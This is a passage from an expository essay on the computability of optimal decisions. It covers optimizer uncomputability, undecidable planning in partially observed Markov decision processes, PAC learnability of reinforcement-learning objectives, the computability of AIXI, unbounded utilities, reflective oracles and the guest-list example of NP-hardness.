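A program can still approximate a best setting from below. It starts with 0.333… and changes the nth decimal to 7 whenever program n turns out to print 3. The number only rises, and it converges to the lowest safe setting. *Cheap Non-standard Analysis and Computability* (2018) proves that every computable function on an interval has a best point that a program can approximate from below and one that it can approximate from above.

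The same paper proves that a best point is computable if it is isolated, meaning no other best point is close to it. To find it, we take an interval that contains no other best point, divide it into small pieces, estimate the maximum on each, and discard any piece whose maximum is clearly lower than another's. Repeating this with smaller pieces locates the point as precisely as we like. A function like Specker's must therefore have infinitely many best points, with others arbitrarily close to each.

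### Settling for slightly less

An agent that gives up on the exact maximum can still get a value very close to it. It can test the 101 settings 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, estimate each value to within 0.002, and choose the setting with the highest estimate. This works because the dents have slopes of at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the slope of f is at most 1.

Every setting is within 0.005 of one that the agent tests, so the best tested setting is worth at most 0.005 less than the maximum. Because the agent relies on estimates, it may choose a different setting, but that setting is worth at most 0.004 less than the best one tested, so the total loss is at most 0.009.

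A finer grid and better estimates make the loss as small as we like. The method doesn't require a slope of at most 1, because for any computable f on [0,1] a program can calculate how fine the grid must be. The mailing-list post *Limit computable maximum* (Moody, 2021) uses such grids to approximate the maximum value.

As the grid gets finer, the values converge to the maximum, but the chosen settings may keep jumping from one part of the dial to another. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) allows for this by defining an optimizer as a program whose value approaches the best achievable value as it runs longer, even if the action it selects changes infinitely often.

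### Two nearly equal peaks

Even when each function in a family has an easily computable best point, there may be no single method that finds it for all of them. Suppose f has two peaks of height 1, at 0.25 and 0.75. For each n, we run program n on its own number and lower the left peak by 2^(−t) if it prints "left" at step t, or the right peak by the same amount if it prints "right". The resulting function is computable for every n and always has a best point at 0.25 or 0.75.

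Suppose some method M could find a best point of each of these functions to within 0.1. We could then write a program q that takes a number n, applies M to the nth function, and prints "left" or "right" depending on which peak M finds. When q runs on its own number, it prints the name of the peak M found, which lowers that peak. M's answer is therefore wrong, so no such method exists.

The choice is off by 0.5 on the dial but lowers the value by only 2^(−t). Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023), in *Computability of Optimizers*, prove a general theorem about such cases. Roughly, if a small change in a problem's parameters can make the best action jump by a distance κ, then no program can find the best action for all parameters to within a fixed error smaller than κ/2. This can happen even when the best achievable value is computable.

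One of their examples is an investor who divides money between two stocks to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. There are n equally likely outcomes. In outcome i, the first stock multiplies the money in it by i, and the second multiplies it by iα. The investor should put all the money into the first stock if α is less than 1, and all of it into the second if α is greater than 1. At α = 1, every division is equally good.

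A program that receives α as a sequence of approximations can't always tell whether α is above or below 1. Splitting the money equally between the two stocks puts at most half of it in the wrong one, and no program can guarantee to improve on this by any fixed margin. But if α is 1.000000001, choosing the wrong stock costs the investor only about a billionth of their wealth.

In 1984, Thomas Cover published an algorithm whose portfolios converge to an optimal one. Lee and colleagues point out that, by their theorem, no computable rule can tell an investor when to stop such an algorithm with a guarantee that the portfolio is within a given distance of an optimal one. The investor can know that the portfolio's value is nearly optimal without knowing whether the portfolio itself is close to the one the algorithm will converge to.

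The theorem also applies to a small neural network with three inputs and three hidden units. No program can find weights that minimise the squared error for every set of real-valued training data, or even come within a certain fixed distance of such weights. This result concerns the network's weights rather than its behaviour. In the proof, the two competing sets of weights have opposite signs, but the two networks' outputs differ only by a small number ε times the third input.

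Linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, have the same problem when their coefficients are real numbers. Standard algorithms solve them exactly when the coefficients are whole numbers, because an algorithm can then detect ties.

Later papers extend these results. *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions* (2025) proves that no general algorithm can find the optimal rule in a standard problem of compressing data within a distortion limit. *On the Non-Computability of Convex Optimization Problems* (2024) shows that the best point can be uncomputable even when the objective is strictly convex, so there is at most one best point. The difficulty there comes from the limits on the agent's choices.

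For example, suppose the agent wants to set the dial as high as the rules permit. Let s_k be 1 minus the probability that a random program halts within k steps. As k grows, s_k falls towards 1 − Ω, which is uncomputable. The rules permit a setting x exactly when g(x) = 0, where g(x) is the sum over all k of 2^(−k) times the amount, if any, by which x exceeds s_k. This g is convex and computable, but the highest permitted setting is 1 − Ω. If the rules allowed g(x) to be slightly above 0, the agent could choose s_k for a large k, because g(s_k) is at most 2^(−k).

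### Planning without seeing the state

In all these cases the agent could come close to the best value, though sometimes only if it was allowed to break a rule very slightly. In planning, even that can be impossible. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has finite sets of states and actions, a starting state, and a probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The agent sees the current state before it acts. In a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, it receives only an observation, which may be the same in several states.

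Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no program can determine, for every planning problem of this kind, whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold (*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, 1999). The agent knows all the probabilities, which can be simple fractions, but the plan can be any length.

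They adapted a result about probabilistic automata. A probabilistic automaton has finitely many states and reads a string of letters. Each letter moves it to a random next state with fixed probabilities. It accepts the string if it ends in one of its accepting states. No program can determine, for every automaton and threshold, whether the automaton accepts some string with a probability above the threshold.

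We can turn any such automaton into a planning problem for an agent that makes no observations. The letters become actions, so a string becomes a plan. We add a "stop" action, which leads from an accepting state to the goal and from any other state to a dead end. A plan followed by "stop" succeeds with exactly the probability that the automaton accepts the string. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that planning with observations includes planning without them as a special case, so it is undecidable too.

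### Why a blind agent can face an undecidable problem

*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents two proofs of the result about automata. The first, published by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969, starts from a puzzle that Post proved undecidable in 1946. We are given several kinds of domino, each with a word on its top half and a word on its bottom half, and we can use as many copies of each as we like. The puzzle is to find a row of dominoes in which the top words and the bottom words spell the same thing. No program can determine for every set of dominoes whether such a row exists, because we can design the dominoes so that a matching row spells out the record of a given program running until it halts.

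The same idea gives a world in which a blind agent must solve the puzzle. The words on the dominoes consist of 1s and 2s, and each action places a domino to the left of the row so far. The world stores a hidden top bit and a hidden bottom bit rather than the row itself. The probability that the top bit is 1 equals the top row read as a decimal, so the row 21 gives 0.21. When the new domino's top word is 21, the top bit becomes 1 with probability 0.21, keeps its old value with probability 0.01, and otherwise becomes 0. If its probability of being 1 was 0.1 before, it is now 0.21 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.211. The bottom bit follows the bottom row in the same way.

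Let p and q be the two rows read as decimals. The rows match exactly when p = q. When the agent places the first domino, the world secretly selects one of three tests:

| Probability of the test | Hidden bits | The agent succeeds if | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Two independent top bits | They are not both 1 | 1 − p² |
| 1/4 | Two independent bottom bits | They are not both 1 | 1 − q² |
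| 1/2 | One top bit and one bottom bit | They are both 1 | pq |

The total probability of success is 1/2 − (p − q)²/4. It is 1/2 if the rows match and less if they don't. "Stop" fails if the agent hasn't placed a domino.

For example, let domino A have 1 on top and 12 below, and let domino B have 21 on top and 1 below. If the agent places only A, then p = 0.1 and q = 0.12, and it succeeds with probability 0.4999. If it places B and then A, both rows read 121, and it succeeds with probability 0.5. Deciding whether some plan succeeds with probability at least 1/2 is therefore equivalent to solving the puzzle. The same holds for "above 1/2" if we add a hidden lottery whose chance of success shrinks so quickly with each domino that it never makes up for a mismatch.

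Rote also shows that the problem stays undecidable for a single automaton with 11 states, where only the probabilities of the starting states vary. So even for one small world with fixed rules, no general method can answer the question from the agent's initial beliefs.

### When even a nearly best plan is out of reach

In the domino world, a nearly best plan is easy to find, because placing any one domino and stopping succeeds with probability above 0.49 and no plan does better than 0.5. But Anne Condon and Richard Lipton proved in 1989 that in other worlds the best achievable probability can be impossible even to approximate.

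In their construction, the plan must spell out the record of a halting run of some program, again and again. The world has too few states to store the record, so it checks the record by tossing coins. Suppose it has to check that two rows of symbols, of lengths m and n, are equally long. It compares the probabilities of two unlikely events:

- It selects one of the rows at random and tosses two coins for every symbol in it, and all of them land heads. The probability is (4^(−m) + 4^(−n))/2.
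- It tosses one coin for every symbol in both rows, and all of them land heads. The probability is 2^(−(m+n)).

The two events are equally likely if m = n. If the lengths differ by even one symbol, the first event is at least 25% more likely than the second, and tossing more coins for each symbol makes the difference as large as we like. The agent repeats the record until such events have happened often enough to count as evidence. If the program halts, some plan succeeds with probability close to 1. If it never halts, every record contains an error and every plan is very likely to fail. Lipton describes the result in *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness* (2009) as showing that randomness can turn a weak model of computation into a universal one.

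Therefore, no program can find, for every such world, a finite plan whose probability of success is within 0.1 of the best achievable. If one could, we could calculate the plan's probability of success and learn from it whether the program in question halts. The agent can still evaluate longer and longer plans and keep the best one so far. That plan's probability of success approaches the best achievable value from below, but the agent never knows how much better a longer plan might be.

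### What observation, deadlines and discounting restore

If the agent can see the full state, the problem becomes easy. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* explains that linear programming can construct policies in polynomial time for many kinds of fully observed processes, as long as the states are listed explicitly. An agent that could see the hidden bits in the domino world wouldn't need a matching row. It could keep placing dominoes until the bits were right for the test it faced, then stop and succeed with probability 1.

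A fully observed state contains everything that matters for the future, so the agent can often choose its action from the current state alone. A blind agent has to use its belief, the probability it gives to each state. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, and the number the agent can reach keeps growing as the plan gets longer.

A deadline also makes the problem decidable, because there are then only finitely many deterministic policies to check. Limiting the policy's memory can also make it decidable. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) is about whether policies with little memory can bring the probability of reaching the goal as close to 1 as we like. This question is NP-complete, so it can be decided, though probably not quickly.

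With discounting, the agent can come within any ε of the best achievable value by ignoring everything after a certain step, as in the discounted Prisoner's Dilemma. But estimates can't confirm that the best value exactly equals a given threshold, and Madani and colleagues prove that it remains undecidable whether some policy is worth more than the threshold. They prove the same for average rewards and for the task of avoiding certain states.

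| What the agent faces | Is some policy above the threshold? | Can a program always find a policy within ε of the best? |
|---|---|---|
| Full observation | Decidable | Yes |
| Partial observation with a deadline | Decidable | Yes |
| Partial observation with discounting | Undecidable | Yes |
| Partial observation with neither | Undecidable | No |

### Learning from finite data

An agent that can see every state may still not know the transition probabilities. It then has to estimate them from experience, and whether a finite amount of experience is enough depends on its objective. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin consider an agent that can try actions, see which state follows, and return to the starting state at any time before it must commit to a policy.

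An objective is a function that gives every infinite history a score. It is PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if the agent can find an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. This number can't depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

That is why no fixed number of trials was enough in the earlier example, where one button was broken, the other worked once in a billion pushes, and the agent wanted a push to succeed eventually. If success at step t is worth 0.9^t instead, the working button is worth less than 10^(−8), so the agent loses almost nothing by treating it as broken.

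Yang and colleagues prove that every uniformly continuous objective is learnable by turning it into a task with a deadline:

1. Choose a number of steps H such that any two histories that agree for H steps have scores that differ by only a small fraction of ε.
2. Give each history of H steps the score it would have if one fixed state and action were repeated forever afterwards.
3. Treat every history of up to H steps as a separate state, pay the score at step H, and use an existing learning algorithm for tasks with a deadline.

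Continuity guarantees that H exists, but a learning program also needs its value. If the objective is computable, a program can calculate a suitable H from ε, and it can also calculate the scores in the second step. Every computable objective is therefore learnable by an actual program.

They apply this to reward machines, whose rewards depend on earlier events. For example, a reward machine could give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal only if the agent has never stepped into a fire. If every reward is at most 1 and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the rewards after the first 66 steps are together worth less than 0.01.

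Learning can still be impractical. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are more than 10^105 possible histories of 66 steps, and the definition of learnability sets no limit on how quickly the number of samples may grow. For a reward machine, a more efficient method is to add the machine's current state to the state of the world instead of remembering the whole history.

For goals stated in linear temporal logic, such as visiting a place infinitely often, researchers have also found learnable substitutes. One method, by Bozkurt and others, gives a discounted reward for each visit. Yang and colleagues prove that this objective is computable and therefore learnable. But the best policy for this objective is guaranteed to be best for the original goal only in a limit that no actual choice of discount factors reaches, so the agent learns to satisfy a slightly different goal.

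Continuity isn't necessary for an objective to be learnable, since Yang and colleagues construct a learnable objective that doesn't meet their condition. They know of no objective like it in earlier work, and they conjecture that their condition covers most, if not all, learnable objectives that researchers have proposed.

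## What can be computed when the agent does not know its world?

The learning agents that Yang, Littman and Carbin studied can see every state and know how many there are. An agent that knows less has no single outcome map, so it replaces eval with a probability distribution over histories for each policy. The value of a policy is then its expected utility.

### When expected utility is computable

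Suppose a program can compute U and the probability of every finite beginning of a history, and each step adds one of finitely many symbols. Then for any ε there is a number n such that the first n steps determine U to within ε. The program can therefore approximate the expected utility by listing the possible n-step beginnings, multiplying the approximate utility of each by its probability, and adding the results.

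Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, give the general rule that if a distribution is computable, so is the expected value of any computable function with values between 0 and 1. The proof starts from the weaker fact that a program can approximate the expected value of any non-negative computable function from below. Applying this to U gives lower bounds on the expected utility, and applying it to 1 − U gives upper bounds.

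If U has no upper bound, we can bound the expected utility only from below. For example, we can run all programs in parallel so that at most one of them halts at each step. Let outcome n have probability 2^(−n). Its utility is 2^(n−m) if program m halts at step n, and 0 if no program halts then. These probabilities and utilities are easy to compute. A program m that halts adds 2^(−n) × 2^(n−m) = 2^(−m) to the expected utility, and a program that never halts adds nothing. The mth binary digit of the expected utility after the point is therefore 1 exactly when program m halts, so no program can compute the expected utility.

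### How an observation can make probabilities uncomputable

An agent learns by conditioning, which means replacing its probabilities with the probabilities given what it has observed. If the observation has positive probability, the agent can do this by dividing one probability by another. But when the agent observes a real quantity exactly, every possible value usually has probability 0, so it would have to divide by 0. Mathematicians have other definitions of conditioning for this case, but Ackerman and colleagues prove that the result can be uncomputable even when the original distribution is computable.

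Their proof hides the halting times of all programs in the distribution, and a simple example shows how this can work. The world draws a hidden program number n with probability 2^(−n). It then produces a number X between 0 and 1 by tossing a fair coin for each binary digit, except that if program n halts at step h, digit h comes from a coin that gives 0 with probability 2/3. We can simulate this world to any accuracy, because producing the first k digits requires running program n for only k steps.

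Suppose the agent observes that X is exactly 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary. It compares the probability of program n with that of a program it knows to loop forever.

- If program n never halts, the observation leaves the ratio of the two probabilities unchanged.
- If program n halts at an odd step, where the digit is 0, the ratio increases by a factor of 4/3.
- If program n halts at an even step, where the digit is 1, the ratio falls to 2/3 of what it was.

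An agent that could compute its new probabilities could therefore solve the halting problem.

Ackerman and colleagues also explain why statisticians rarely meet this difficulty. Conditioning is computable if the measurement includes independent noise whose distribution is smooth enough and has a bounded, computable density. It is also computable when observations come from a discrete set, as they do for an agent that receives one of finitely many symbols at each step. But both results assume that the probabilities are computable, and they are not for an agent that gives every computable world some probability.

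### How AIXI chooses

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a theoretical ideal of an agent that can learn to act in any computable environment. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, set out the definition, which has four parts:

1. **Hypotheses.** An environment ν gives the probability of every finite sequence of percepts, given the agent's actions. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below.
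2. **Mixture.** Each environment gets a positive weight w_ν. A common choice is 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The mixture ξ is the weighted sum of all their predictions, ξ = Σ w_ν ν. As percepts arrive, environments that predicted them well gain influence.
3. **Value.** To value an action, AIXI averages over the percepts that might follow, assumes that it will then take the best next action, averages again, and so on. It adds up the rewards, either up to a fixed last step or forever with later rewards discounted.
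4. **Policy.** AIXI takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose the mixture contained only two environments. In the first, which has weight 2/3, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. In the second, which has weight 1/3, the rewards are swapped. If the agent has two steps left, pulling the left lever first has an expected total reward of 2/3 + 1 = 5/3, because the agent can tell from the first reward which lever to pull next. Pulling the right lever first has an expected total reward of 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. The agent therefore pulls the left lever first and switches if it gets nothing.

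The full mixture also contains programs that eventually stop producing percepts. Wyeth and Hutter explain that we can't leave these out, because no algorithm can determine which programs will keep producing percepts forever. The probabilities of the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than 1. A function ν that allows this is called a semimeasure. It satisfies ν(x) ≥ Σ ν(xa) for every history x, where the sum is over every possible next symbol a.

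### How uncomputable AIXI is

Leike and Hutter measure how hard AIXI is to compute using the arithmetical hierarchy, the finite levels of the hierarchy that Blass used for games. Each level corresponds to a form of question that ends in a condition a program can check for any given numbers.

| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Δ₁ | Whatever is computable |
| Σ₁ | Questions of the form "Is there a k such that …?", such as whether a program halts |
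| Δ₂ | Whatever is limit-computable, or equivalently computable with the answers to all Σ₁ questions |
| Π₂ | Questions of the form "Is there, for every m, a k such that …?", such as whether a program prints infinitely many digits |
| Δ₃ | Whatever is computable with the answers to all Π₂ questions |
| Δ₄ | Whatever is computable with the answers to all questions of the form "Is there an i such that for every m there is a k such that …?" |

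The next table gives the levels at which Leike and Hutter placed optimal and ε-optimal policies. For finite lifetimes, the question is whether one program can find the best policy for every lifetime, since a lookup table can store the best policy for any single one.

| Agent | Lifetime | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Finite | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
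| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Infinite, discounted | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIXI with its original value function | Finite | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI with its original value function | Infinite, discounted | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI with a value function that counts every reward | Finite | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI with a value function that counts every reward | Infinite, discounted | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |

Optimal policies are one level harder than ε-optimal ones because ties between actions, like ties between outcomes, are harder to confirm than strict preferences. Leike and Hutter point out that ε can shrink towards 0 over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses very little by being only ε-optimal.

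The other extra level comes from Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite lifetime, which counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and then the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the original definition the first action is worth nothing, so the agent takes the second. Counting every reward the agent receives corrects this and also makes the value easier to approximate, because looking further ahead can then only add rewards.

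The levels in the table are upper bounds. Leike and Hutter also prove that no version of AIXI is computable, whichever programming language determines the weights. For some languages, the infinite-lifetime version with the original value function is at least as hard as every Π₂ question, and therefore not limit-computable, even if the agent only needs an ε-optimal policy.

Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent can guide practical research only if it is limit-computable, because an ordinary program can't approximate an agent that isn't. AIXI is limit-computable if it counts every reward and only has to be ε-optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that this version still isn't lower semicomputable.

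### What the mixture adds to the difficulty

AIXI needs little computation to evaluate an outcome, because it receives each reward directly and only has to discount and add. If it knew its environment, and the environment was computable and never ended, a program could compute an ε-optimal policy. The remaining difficulty comes from the mixture over possible environments that AIXI uses in place of a known one.

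One reason is that the mixture's probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1 by an unknown amount. If an environment never ends, the probabilities add up to 1. A program can then compute the probability of each percept, because subtracting the rising estimates for all the others from 1 gives an upper limit that falls to the true value. In the mixture, that limit stays too high by the unknown amount.

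The other reason is that the mixture contains every computable environment, including any built using a computable agent. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. We could then write an environment that runs this program and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows the policy exactly. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 1 at every step.

This environment is computable, so it has some weight w > 0 in the mixture. It predicts every percept with certainty, so its weight never falls below w while the agent is in it. If we scale values so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, deviating is always worth at least w. But AIXI learns to predict the rewards that its policy brings, so its estimate of the policy's value falls towards 0. Once the estimate is below w, deviating is better, which contradicts the assumption that the policy is optimal.

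Even a policy that is only close to optimal can be uncomputable. Leike and Hutter design a programming language that gives weight 1/2 to one particular environment. In that environment, after a signal that encodes the number n, one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every later step. The other gives a reward of 1 at every later step if program n halts, and otherwise the environment ends. All other environments share a total weight of at most 1/8, in their usual proportions. Even if they all favour the wrong action, the value of the right one is still at least 1/8 higher. Any policy within 1/9 of optimal must therefore determine whether program n halts.

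This proof depends on a language chosen for the purpose, so it doesn't show that ε-optimal policies are uncomputable for every choice of weights. Time-bounded versions of AIXI avoid the difficulty by limiting how long each program may run.

### Utilities without an upper bound

AIXI's rewards are between 0 and 1, and their discounted sum is bounded. Without a bound, expected utility may not exist. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (De Blanc, 2007) considers an agent that sends whole numbers to an unknown machine and gets a whole number back for each. The agent assigns a positive probability to every computable function that fits the answers so far, and a program can compute a positive lower bound for each of these probabilities. De Blanc proves that if the utility function U is computable, the expected utility of an untried input exists exactly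 when U is bounded.

Suppose that utility equals the number the machine returns, and that a hypothesis k bits long has probability 2^(−k). The hypothesis "the machine will return 2^n" takes about 2 log₂ n bits plus a fixed number, say 50, so its probability is about 2^(−50)/n². For n = 100, this hypothesis adds more than 10^11 to the expected utility. Larger values of n add even more, so the sum has no finite value.

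We might try to avoid this with a utility that grows very slowly or with probabilities that fall very quickly. But de Blanc's proof covers every unbounded computable U and every prior with a computable lower limit:

1. Let B(n) be the largest number printed by any of the first n programs. Like the busy beaver functions, B(n) exceeds every computable function for infinitely many n.
2. For each program that prints a number N, there is a hypothesis that runs the program and then returns the first answer whose utility is at least N in size, whether positive or negative.
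3. A program can calculate a lower limit on the probability of each of these hypotheses. Let 1/q(n) be the smallest of the limits for the first n programs. The function q is computable, so B(n) exceeds q(n) infinitely often.
4. Each time this happens, some hypothesis has a utility of at least B(n) in size and a probability of at least 1/q(n). It therefore contributes at least 1 in size to the sum.

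A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more can't converge.

An agent can refuse to play the St. Petersburg game, but here the problem affects every input the agent hasn't tried, because any of them might return an enormous number. More evidence doesn't help, because infinitely many of these hypotheses fit any finite set of answers.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything they perceive. If U is unbounded above, in a sense that a program can verify, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If U is also unbounded below in the same sense, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

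This condition is weaker than computability. By the argument about deadlines, a computable U must be bounded if each percept is one of finitely many symbols. Now suppose U is the number of 1s before the first 0, or 0 if no 0 ever comes. This U isn't continuous, so no program computes it, but a program can verify that the utility is 3 after reading 1110. It can verify arbitrarily large utilities in this way, so de Blanc's theorem applies.

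De Blanc suggests several ways to ensure that expected utility exists. The agent could consider fewer environments, or its utility could depend on something other than its perceptions, though a similar argument might then apply. Expected utility can also be finite when the utility function is unbounded but uncomputable. De Blanc finds that this is the case if the utility of a sequence of percepts is its Kolmogorov complexity. In his example of a prior, program i has weight 2^(−i), while the complexity of what it can produce grows only logarithmically in i. He considers a bounded utility function the simplest solution, since the expected utility then always exists.

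### What the missing probability means

Even with a bounded utility, the agent has to interpret probabilities that add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter discuss two interpretations. The missing probability may be the chance that the history ends, which they call death, or it may be ignorance, meaning that some hypotheses don't specify what happens next.

They illustrate this with an environment that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the environment ends before giving the reward. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). An agent that always takes the safe action gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes the risky action receives its reward at step t with probability 2^(−t). If it gets nothing once the environment ends, its expected total is the sum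 of 2 × 2^(−t) × 2^(−t) over t = 1, 2, 3, …, which is 2/3.

Wyeth and Hutter calculate these two values. The other rows of the table follow from the definitions.

| What the agent does with the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all rewards until the environment ends | 1 | 2/3 |
| Counts only histories that never end, as AIXI originally did | 1 | 0 |
| Normalises, so that the remaining probabilities add up to 1 | 1 | 2 |
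| Assumes the worst, with 1 and 2 as the possible rewards | 1 | 4/3 |
| Assumes the worst, with 0, 1 and 2 as the possible rewards | 1 | 2/3 |

Normalising removes the danger completely, because it ignores the possibility that the environment will end. The last two rows use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when some of the probability is missing. For a utility function that is never negative, the integral is

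∫ ν(U ≥ b) db, from b = 0 to ∞,

where ν(U ≥ b) is the probability that ν guarantees to histories worth at least b. For bounded utilities this equals the lowest expected utility the agent could have, whichever way we distribute the missing probability among the possible continuations.

In the fourth row, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. The reward at step t is then 2 with probability 2^(−t) and 1 otherwise, so the total is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, and the agent takes the risk. In the last row, the worst continuation gives 0, and the agent plays safe. Its choice therefore depends on whether its list of possible rewards includes 0, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0.

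Under the death interpretation, subtracting 2 from every reward can change the agent's choices, though it makes no difference in an environment that never ends. In this example, the safe action would give a reward of −1 and the risky action 0, so the risky policy would become the better one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter found in 2016 that agents whose rewards are all negative can become suicidal for this reason.

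Wyeth and Hutter use both interpretations to extend AIXI from rewards to other utility functions. They prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous, including when it assigns values to histories that end. Continuity then requires a history that ends very late to have almost the same value as the infinite histories that begin the same way.

The Choquet integral can also be easier to compute. If U is continuous and never negative, and both U and the environment are lower semicomputable, then the best achievable value is lower semicomputable. A program can estimate the value of every policy from below and keep the highest estimate. This works because new evidence that a history continues never lowers the worst-case estimate. Under the death interpretation, the same evidence can lower the estimate, since continuing may be worse than ending.

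Wyeth and Hutter note that this doesn't improve the result for ε-optimal AIXI, which only needs values to be limit-computable. Conditioning on a history also often destroys lower semicomputability, though a policy that was optimal at the start remains optimal later, except after histories with total probability 0. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a chance of death, but they admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

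### Worlds that contain similar agents

AIXI can learn any computable environment, but an environment that contains another AIXI isn't computable. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied a similar problem in game theory, where players learn each other's strategies. Their result requires each player to give some probability to what the others actually do, a condition they called a grain of truth. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

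*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. A question consists of a randomized program T, an input, and a fraction p. The oracle must answer "yes" if T prints 1 on that input with probability above p, and "no" if T prints 0 with probability above 1 − p. Otherwise, it may answer at random.

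This freedom avoids a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". Either answer would be wrong if the oracle gave it with certainty. But if the oracle gives each answer with probability 1/2, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the rules allow either answer.

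The same freedom removes the difficulty with ties. Suppose an agent has two actions, α and β, with values V(α) and V(β) between 0 and 1. It takes a program that prints 1 with probability (1 + V(α) − V(β))/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers "yes" and the agent chooses α. If the actions tie, the oracle may give either answer, and both actions are optimal. A program with access to the oracle can therefore carry out an exactly optimal policy. The oracle also assigns the missing probability to possible percepts, so the probabilities add up to 1.

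Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm builds a growing table of approximate answers, checks it by running the programs for a limited time, and backtracks when it finds an inconsistency, but each answer eventually settles.

So no program can use reflective oracles to solve the halting problem. If one could, it could also compute this limit-computable oracle's answers to within 1/3 in finite time. It could then predict the answer to a question about itself and reliably do the opposite, which the definition of a reflective oracle rules out.

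For any computable game between several such agents, there are limit-computable policies that form a Nash equilibrium. Learning to play an equilibrium is harder. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents who don't know the rules repeatedly show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. With suitably stubborn initial beliefs, the first agent repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always shows heads, so the second wins only a third of the time. The second never tries tails because it believes that doing so would probably mean never getting any reward again.

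Agents that use Thompson sampling do better. Such an agent occasionally picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, then acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. This makes it explore enough that, for any ε > 0, the probability that its policy is within ε of a best response converges to 1.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) revise this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They write that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, did not give a fully correct formulation or proof of a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They give a proof for repeated games and extend reflective oracles from two symbols to any finite number. They also construct an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them and has consistent beliefs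 about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also addresses the grain-of-truth problem for self-predicting agents, using reflective oracles and a new variant called a reflective universal inductor.

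## Is judging an outcome easier than finding an action that produces it?

In the 2020 exchange, the first commenter said that judging how much we like an outcome is easier than working out how to bring it about. Rabin's game is an extreme example, because a program can tell who has won but no program can play the winning strategy. Most agents run out of time long before they meet a problem that no program can solve. Programs can do both of the tasks these agents face, but one may take a second and the other longer than the age of the universe.

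### A guest list with 100 names

An agent planning a party must decide whether to invite each of 100 people. There are 400 conditions, each about three people, such as "invite Ann, or invite Ben, or leave out Carl". A guest list is worth 1 if it meets every condition and 0 otherwise.

To judge a list, the agent goes through the conditions and looks up at most 1,200 names. But there are 2^100 possible lists, about 1.27 × 10^30, and judging them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Good algorithms rule out most lists without looking at them, and they solve many problems of this size quickly, but the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially with the number of names.

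P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers a program can check in polynomial time when given a certificate, a piece of evidence of at most polynomial length. For example, "Can any guest list meet these conditions?" is in NP, and a suitable guest list is the certificate. If the answer is "no", no certificate passes the check. Every question in P is also in NP, because a program that can answer the question in polynomial time doesn't need a certificate.

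Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. Stephen Cook proved in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971) that questions like the one about the guest list are as hard as any in NP. A fast method for answering them would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. The agent could also use it to find the list itself. It would ask whether a suitable list exists that includes Ann, fix that choice according to the answer, then ask the same about Ben, and have a complete list after 100 questions.

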